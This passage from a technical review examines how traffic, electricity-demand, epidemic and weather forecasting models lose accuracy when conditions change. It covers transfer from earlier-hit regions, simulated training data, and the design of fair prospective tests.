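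The rise in error also varies a lot between the four Californian networks. Graph WaveNet's error rose by 12 percent on PEMS03, 67 percent on PEMS07, 79 percent on PEMS04 and 140 percent on PEMS08. Wang and colleagues attribute the small rise on PEMS03 to a smaller change in the relations between its sensors. But the multi-year study and the embedding study may have used different data under the name PEMS03. In the embedding study, STID with PCA embeddings has an error of 9.18 on PEMS03 in 2019, well below any model's same-year error in the multi-year study.

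There is also some evidence that the sensors were not mixed up. On PEMS03 and PEMS04, Wang and colleagues found that the shapes of daily traffic were about as similar across years as within one year, but the ranking of neighbouring sensors by traffic changed. Mixing up sensors should have made the daily shapes less similar across years, unless most sensors on these highways have similar shapes anyway.

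Fine-tuning's success doesn't show whether wrong labels or outdated habits caused the loss of accuracy, since new embeddings would correct either. Researchers could test this by matching each sensor in the later year to the earlier sensor with the most similar average daily pattern, then giving the later sensor the earlier one's embedding. If this restored most of STID's accuracy without any training, wrong labels would be the likely cause.

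### Tests over several years

Wang and colleagues trained models on New York speeds from spring 2019 and tested them in each of the next three years. If embeddings simply went out of date, they should hurt accuracy more each year. The table gives the MAE of each model, including an LSTM with no location-specific parameters.

| Test year | LSTM | Graph WaveNet | STAEformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.19 | 4.77 | 4.70 |
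| 2020 | 4.50 | 6.79 | 6.15 |
| 2021 | 6.07 | 7.41 | 7.16 |
| 2022 | 5.54 | 5.99 | 6.02 |

Graph WaveNet was 2.29 points worse than the LSTM in 2020, 1.34 points worse in 2021 and only 0.45 points worse in 2022. STAEformer's disadvantage shrank in the same way. What the models had learned about each road was oldest in 2022 but reduced accuracy least then, presumably because traffic had become more like that of 2019 again. How much a place has changed may therefore matter more than how old the model is. These results come from one city, and the test dates are uncertain. The study lists them as mid-May to August, but its 2020 figures are the same as those in ST-OOD, whose test ended on 31 May.

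In *SeoulMMOD*, Yu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used post-pandemic mobile-phone records to estimate hourly trips between Seoul's 25 districts by six modes of travel. They trained five models on data from 2024 and used them to make 24-hour forecasts throughout 2025. The same-year column shows results for versions trained on the first 70 percent of 2024 and tested on the last 20 percent.

| Model | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
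|---|---|---|---|
| STAEformer | 21.37 | 25.83 | 21% |
| iTransformer | 25.33 | 28.08 | 11% |
| MTGNN | 27.40 | 32.35 | 18% |
| Graph WaveNet | 27.55 | 33.47 | 21% |
| AGCRN | 30.37 | 35.77 | 18% |

iTransformer handles each pair of districts separately with the same parameters, so it has no stored knowledge of particular places, and its error rose the least. STAEformer lost more but was still 8 percent more accurate than iTransformer in 2025. The three models with learned graphs were less accurate than iTransformer in both years. In Seoul, location embeddings may thus have lost some of their value in a year without becoming harmful, though STAEformer differs from iTransformer in other ways too.

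Seasonal differences don't explain the rise. The 2024 test covers only the end of the year, but STAEformer's error was also about 20 percent higher in autumn and winter 2025. Part of the rise may still be because 2025 was harder to forecast. Unfortunately, Yu and colleagues did not test a historical average on 2025. This baseline forecasts the usual number of trips for each pair of districts at each hour of the week, so it relies only on local habits. In 2024 its error was only about 6 percent above STAEformer's and lower than that of the other four models in the table.

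Some recent models derive a location's description from its latest readings. VaryST (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compresses each sensor's past seven days of readings into a vector that serves as an embedding. It then finds the 64 sensors with the most similar vectors and uses them to help with the forecast. When a sensor's traffic changes, its vector changes, and so does the set of sensors used to help forecast it.

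Guo and colleagues trained VaryST on Californian highway data from 2011 and tested it on every year from 2012 to 2017 without updating it. Its MAE was 16 to 22 percent lower each year than that of STOP, which, like STONE, looks for lasting relations. The margin may come partly from the week of history that VaryST uses. Without that history, VaryST's error on PEMS03 rose from 13.95 to 15.95, and Guo and colleagues do not say whether STOP was given as much history.

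In the ordinary same-year tests, STID also had a week of history, and VaryST still had a lower error on all four Californian networks, by 4 to 10 percent. Recent data can therefore provide at least as much information about a location as a learned embedding, and they don't go out of date. However, a new sensor needs a week of readings before VaryST has its usual input.

A system in Paris also seems to have lost little accuracy over time. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) describes a network that estimates traffic from about 1,600 counters. Without retraining, its relative error was slightly above the 2022 to 2025 range for the same months in January and February 2026, then stayed within that range from March to August. This task is easier than forecasting because the network estimates the readings of hidden counters from other counters at the same hour. Only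 1,376 of the 1,579 counters were still reporting, and if those that failed were the less reliable ones, the 2026 error would be lower than it would have been with all the counters working.

### The missing reference

None of these studies compares the old model with one trained on the later year, so none can measure the transfer gap exactly. The multi-year study has a table that looks as if it includes this comparison, probably because two columns are mislabeled "PEMS03-2019" and "PEMS04-2019". The figures in those columns, which sit beside the results for models from 2018, are the same as the 2018 results elsewhere in the study.

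A proper test would train STID with and without embeddings on the same months of each year, then test all four models on the later year. Suppose that for California, of the two models trained on the later year, STID with embeddings had an error of about 14 and the version without them about 16. Embeddings would then be worth using, as long as they were retrained on recent data. If STID with embeddings did no better than the version without them, traffic would have become less tied to location, and retraining the embeddings would not help.

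The test should also include a historical average and versions with embeddings fine-tuned on one, three and seven days of new data. Researchers would have to publish each sensor's identifier and position for both years so others could check that the sensors match.

With only one pair of years, researchers can't tell whether error rose because the model was old or because one of the years was unusual. They could use Yin and colleagues' long highway records to train a model on each of several years and test them all on the same later year. If error rises steadily with the model's age, ordinary change is the cause. If it rises only when a disruption such as 2020 falls between training and testing, embeddings could safely be used for years in periods without disruption.

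## Can a forecaster be right in the first days of a disruption?

Retraining can keep a model up to date in ordinary years, but on the first morning of a disruption, neither retraining nor a daily correction such as the French Kalman filter has new outcomes to use. Any help must come from outside the target's own record, and the main candidate is data from a place where the same disruption began earlier.

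### A week's warning from Italy

Italy's national lockdown began on 9 March 2020, a week before French electricity demand changed. Obst and colleagues used the change in Italian demand to correct their French model from the first day, in four steps:

1. They trained an additive model of Italian demand on data from 2015 to 2019. It resembled the French model but had fewer temperature effects.
2. They fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February 2020 to the latest available day. The new coefficients minus the old ones, δ, describe how Italian demand had changed.
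3. They multiplied δ by ρ, the ratio of French to Italian demand over a year, to allow for the difference in size.
4. They added the result to the French coefficients, so that β_corrected = β_France + ρ · δ.

The researchers left the seasonal curve unchanged, because it is specific to each country and takes a full year of data to learn. Step 3 suits effects measured in megawatts, but it is less suitable for the weights on past demand. Those weights have no units unless the researchers rescaled the inputs, and they would be equal in two countries that differed only in size.

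The table gives the root mean squared error in megawatts. A dash marks figures that the researchers did not report.

| Model | 16–17 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 3,005 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Kalman filter, everyday Q, raised once | 2,674 | 1,902 | 854 |
| Italian correction | 1,984 | 2,364 | 2,713 |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 1,917 | 938 |
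| Italian correction, then fine-tuning on French data | – | 1,912 | 905 |

In the first two days of the lockdown, the correction based on Italian data reduced the error by 34 percent, and the filter reduced it by 11 percent. The uncorrected model's error was 1,085 megawatts before the lockdown, and the Italian correction removed slightly more than half of the increase above that level.

This is direct evidence that forecasts can be improved before local outcomes exist, but it comes from 96 half-hours in one country. The test also starts a day before the official lockdown, when a grid operator might not yet have applied the correction.

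The Italian correction's advantage didn't last, and over the first month the filter was more accurate. From mid-April, the correction made the French forecasts much worse than no correction, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Fine-tuning on French data fixed this, but by then the Italian data added almost nothing. In a weighted combination of forecasters, the Italian correction had a high weight at first, then a lower one as the others caught up.

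### Outbreak models carried between countries

Epidemics also reach some places before others. Panagopoulos, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020), in *Transfer Graph Neural Networks for Pandemic Forecasting*, transferred COVID-19 models between Italy, Spain, France and England to forecast daily new cases in 350 regions, one to fourteen days ahead.

The network treats each country as a graph of regions, with links weighted by the movements of Facebook users. It combines a region's recent cases with those of the regions that people arrive from. Suppose region A has 10 new cases and region B has 40. If a quarter of the recorded movement into A comes from B and the rest takes place within A, the combined value for A is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5. The network learns to turn such values into forecasts.

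For each target country, the researchers used MAML, the meta-learning method, to learn the network's starting weights from the other three countries' data, then fine-tuned the network on local data. Forecasts began on the 15th day of each country's record. The table gives the MAE in cases per region, averaged over all fourteen horizons.

| Method | England | France | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
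| Last day's value | 8.66 | 8.03 | 20.69 | 43.63 |
| Recent average | 8.54 | 7.24 | 19.45 | 42.79 |
| Graph network, all four countries pooled | 13.48 | 12.27 | 24.89 | 59.68 |
| Graph network, local data only | 8.13 | 6.93 | 17.88 | 44.25 |
| Graph network with LSTM, local data only | 7.02 | 7.36 | 17.25 | 35.31 |
| Graph network with meta-learning | 6.84 | 6.13 | 16.69 | 34.65 |

Meta-learning had 14 to 20 percent less error than the recent average, and 2 to 12 percent less than the better local network in each country. For forecasts up to three days ahead, it had only 3 to 8 percent less error than the recent average. ARIMA and a plain LSTM did worse than the recent average in every country.

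The pooled network did worst in the table, perhaps because case counts differed so much between countries, from an average of 7.5 per region in France to 61 in Spain. But it wasn't separately fine-tuned on the target, so the comparison doesn't show that meta-learning is better than pooling followed by fine-tuning.

A more serious problem is that a forecast could draw on data from after its own date. Each country served as the target in turn, including Italy, which the virus reached first. The first Italian forecasts were for 9 March, but the records for the other three countries start between 10 and 13 March. The published procedure also has no calendar cut-off, so a forecast for England in late March could use Italian data from May. The results suggest that the outbreaks had features in common, but they do not show how much a forecaster could have gained from those features at the time.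 They also do not cover a country's first two weeks, which the researchers used for training.

### American forecasts when cases rose fastest

Forecasts that researchers submitted during the pandemic are a stricter test, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected such forecasts every week for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. It compared them with a baseline that predicted no change from the latest week, with a range based on past changes in the counts.

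The teams submitted ranges as well as single values, so the score had to reward both accuracy and honest uncertainty. For a 95 percent interval from l to u, the penalty is

(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Suppose there are 1,300 cases. An interval from 900 to 1,100 has a penalty of 200 + 40 × 200 = 8,200. An interval from 500 to 1,500 has a penalty of 1,000, although it is five times as wide. The weighted interval score combines such penalties for several intervals.

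Only 7 of 22 models beat the no-change baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. Most models did relatively well when cases were near a peak or a low point and worse when cases were rising or falling. They usually forecast too few cases during rises and too many during declines, much as the traffic forecasts in the 2021 competition showed jams clearing gradually. The baseline missed these changes too, but its wider intervals reduced the penalty for missing them.

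Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, was worst while waves were growing, when the forecasts mattered most. The 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub's ensemble, the median of all submitted forecasts, beat the baseline in every phase, but its coverage also fell sharply. As Omicron spread in December 2021, case counts in most places fell outside the ensemble's intervals at every horizon, and the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts.

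Forecasts of deaths were better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the ensemble's score was 39 percent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of outcomes. This is probably because cases rise before deaths, so nearly all the models had an early signal from the same place. But coverage fell below 80 percent during some fast waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan it stayed at 95 percent or more, but the intervals were very wide.

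Influenza forecasters had the same difficulty despite decades of experience with the disease. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only one entry had coverage above 80 percent while US hospital admissions rose and peaked between October 2022 and January 2023. Its name indicates that it relied on human judgment.

The Hub began collecting death forecasts in April 2020 and case forecasts in July, so its results cover new waves of a disease that teams already had data on. The first weeks of the pandemic were probably even harder to forecast.

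### Steering an influenza model through spring 2020

In March 2020, American doctors saw an unseasonal rise in patients with influenza-like illness, partly because COVID-19 has similar symptoms. In *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic*, Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues (2020) tried to adapt EpiDeep, a model that forecasts a flu season from its resemblance to earlier ones. Their system, CALI-Net, adds a second network that uses 15 signals related to COVID-19, including confirmed cases, tests, smart-thermometer readings and tweets about health. It learns from all regions at once because each has only a few weeks of this data.

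The second network also learns to imitate EpiDeep, but mainly in weeks when EpiDeep was accurate. Each past week i has the weight

Φ_i = 1 − (EpiDeep's squared error in week i) / η

where η is the range of EpiDeep's squared errors. If these errors run from 0 to 4, a week with an error of 1 has a weight of 0.75 and a week with an error of 4 has none.

The researchers forecast illness one week ahead for ten US regions and the whole country. During the unusual rise in illness from late February to mid-March, CALI-Net beat EpiDeep in all 11 cases. Over the next four weeks, as illness declined, CALI-Net beat EpiDeep in 6 of the 11. Over the whole period, CALI-Net and Delta Density, an established statistical method that uses only past flu data, were each the best model in 5 cases.

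The two sources seem to have helped at different times. Networks that used only the COVID-19 signals forecast flat or rising illness during the national decline, whereas CALI-Net's forecasts fell with it. But the rise lasted only three weeks, and the researchers collected their data in May 2020, after it had ended. Their inputs may include corrections that were unavailable in March, and they could choose the signals already knowing how illness had changed that spring.

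### Simulated outbreaks in place of a predecessor

When no other place has yet been through a disruption, researchers can try to simulate one. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on about 2 million examples from real outbreaks of respiratory diseases, about 9 million from simulated outbreaks, or a mixture of the two. None of the training data came from COVID-19. They then used the networks to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022.

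All eight versions beat a no-change baseline, and four also beat the Hub's ensemble over the period Lopez and colleagues studied. Two of these four needed case counts for each viral variant, which would have arrived too late for live forecasts, but the other two used only total cases.

Simulated outbreaks were more useful than real ones, and a mixture of the two was best. To find out why, Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real records of other diseases from simulated ones, then applied it to COVID-19. It classified more than 90 percent of the COVID-19 records as simulated, apparently because the simulations covered patterns that earlier epidemics had not produced.

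Influpaint, the model in Lemaitre and Lessler's *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), also did best when trained on a mixture of real and simulated flu seasons. It treats a season as an image and fills in the missing weeks. Compared with the mixture, training only on real seasons raised its error by 9 percent, and training only on simulated ones raised it by 12 percent.

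Osthus and colleagues warn that their comparison with the Hub is not strictly fair, because the Hub's teams had only the data available each week, while the new models received final, corrected counts. They also developed their simulation method after the pandemic, so knowledge of COVID-19 may have indirectly influenced it. A simulator built in 2019 might have produced outbreaks less like the COVID-19 pandemic.

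### Cyclones missing from the training data

Weather researchers can run a cleaner experiment by choosing which disasters a model trains on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five training sets from weather records for 1979 to 2015:

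- all the data
- the data without times when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes storms in Categories 3 to 5
- the data without an equal number of randomly chosen times that had no such storm
- the data without times when such storms occurred in the western Pacific
- the data without times when such storms occurred in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

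The networks trained without strong tropical storms failed to forecast them, and their forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm stronger than any in the training set, they forecast that it would weaken. Removing random times from the training set did not cause this failure, so the cause was the missing storms and not the smaller training set. Forecasts of ordinary weather and of storm tracks remained about as accurate as before, so a forecaster who checked only average accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

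Strong storms in other oceans partly made up for those missing from the training data. Networks trained without strong storms in one basin still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, often to below 970 hectopascals. But in the western Pacific they came close to the fully trained networks on only 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues suspect that these networks had trained on too few strong storms. They could check this by removing the same number of strong storms at random from all oceans. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be the number of storms removed, not their location.

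Later studies of AI weather models are more favourable. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites a study in which two models forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data, and the study attributes the success to similar events in other regions. *Beyond the record* (2026) tested newer models that forecast a range of outcomes, and disputes the claim that AI generally fails on events beyond historical extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested AI models used in live forecasting on 178 tropical cyclones. Their advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near the cyclones than worldwide.

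These successes are compatible with the failure in the removal experiment, because a local record may not be a global one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) poses a stronger challenge. Its generator, trained without 96 extreme storms, still produced storms beyond its training range. However, it received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm. At the start of a disruption, a forecaster often doesn't know that the event will be extreme.

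### Choosing a predecessor in advance

In both the French and the cyclone experiments, data from other regions recovered part of the lost accuracy. The data helped when the same process was at work in both regions, which a forecaster has to judge before the outcomes are known. FourCastNet's training data included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the missing cyclones. These storms didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture.

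Human behaviour is harder to match than storms. Obst and colleagues assumed that France would respond to a lockdown as Italy had, and supported this with a graph of both countries' demand that includes the French lockdown. A forecaster on 15 March could have seen only Italy's response. Neighbouring places can also differ without warning. Influpaint could not reconstruct the start of Florida's 2023–24 flu season, when hospital admissions were far higher than in nearby states.

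The first place hit by a disruption has no earlier case to learn from. Italy was the first European country with a major outbreak, so its grid operator could not have used a correction learned in a neighbouring country. Simulation might fill this gap for epidemics, because researchers understand their basic mechanics, but a simulator of electricity demand in lockdown would have needed assumptions about which businesses would close and what people would do at home.

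Published results probably make the method look better than it is. Researchers who try several predecessors after the event can report only the one that worked, and failed transfers are harder to publish. Sun and colleagues warn that weak baselines and reporting biases can lead to too much optimism about forecasts of unprecedented weather. Lockdown forecasts carry the same risk, since only a few countries had a close neighbour that locked down at a convenient interval before them.

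### What a fair prospective test would require

Retrospective tests can be misleading even when researchers withhold later data from the model. Lemaitre and Lessler's model ranked 5th of 33 in a retrospective test on the 2023–24 flu season with corrected data. The version they submitted during the season ranked 24th of 27. Much of this difference may come from later improvements to the model. In 2024–25, their live forecasts had the lowest average error of 36 models. However, their 90 percent intervals contained only 53 percent of outcomes, compared with 85 percent in the retrospective test.

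*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is a better template. Thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths as the second wave began. The researchers deposited their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so nobody could choose the measure or the weeks that made a favoured model look best. For deaths, several models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead. For cases, they did so only at shorter horizons, and intervals were generally too narrow.

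To test whether a predecessor helps, the plan would also need to fix:

- the rule for deciding that a disruption has begun
- the candidate predecessors, and how to choose and scale the correction
- the rule for dropping the correction once local data are good enough
- the competing forecasts, including the unchanged model, the last value, a self-correcting model and the operator's own manually adjusted forecast

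Forecasters would submit each forecast before the outcome is known, using only the data available that day. The organisers would score the first day, the first three days and the first two weeks separately. Later, they would train a reference model on ample data from the disruption to estimate the transfer gap.

Tests of these forecasters would have to score ordinary days too. Cramer and colleagues point out that a test restricted to turning points can reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic change. Suppose a correction reduces error by 1,000 megawatts on each of the first three days of a real disruption but adds 500 megawatts on each of ten days of false alarms. It would look excellent in a study that covered only lockdowns, but it would increase the operator's total error by 2,000 megawatts.

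The sample size in such a test is the number of separate disruptions, not the number of half-hours or regions. National lockdowns are too rare to provide a large sample, but strikes, school closures and severe storms affect some places before others every year. Grid operators could register a plan now and test it on those events.
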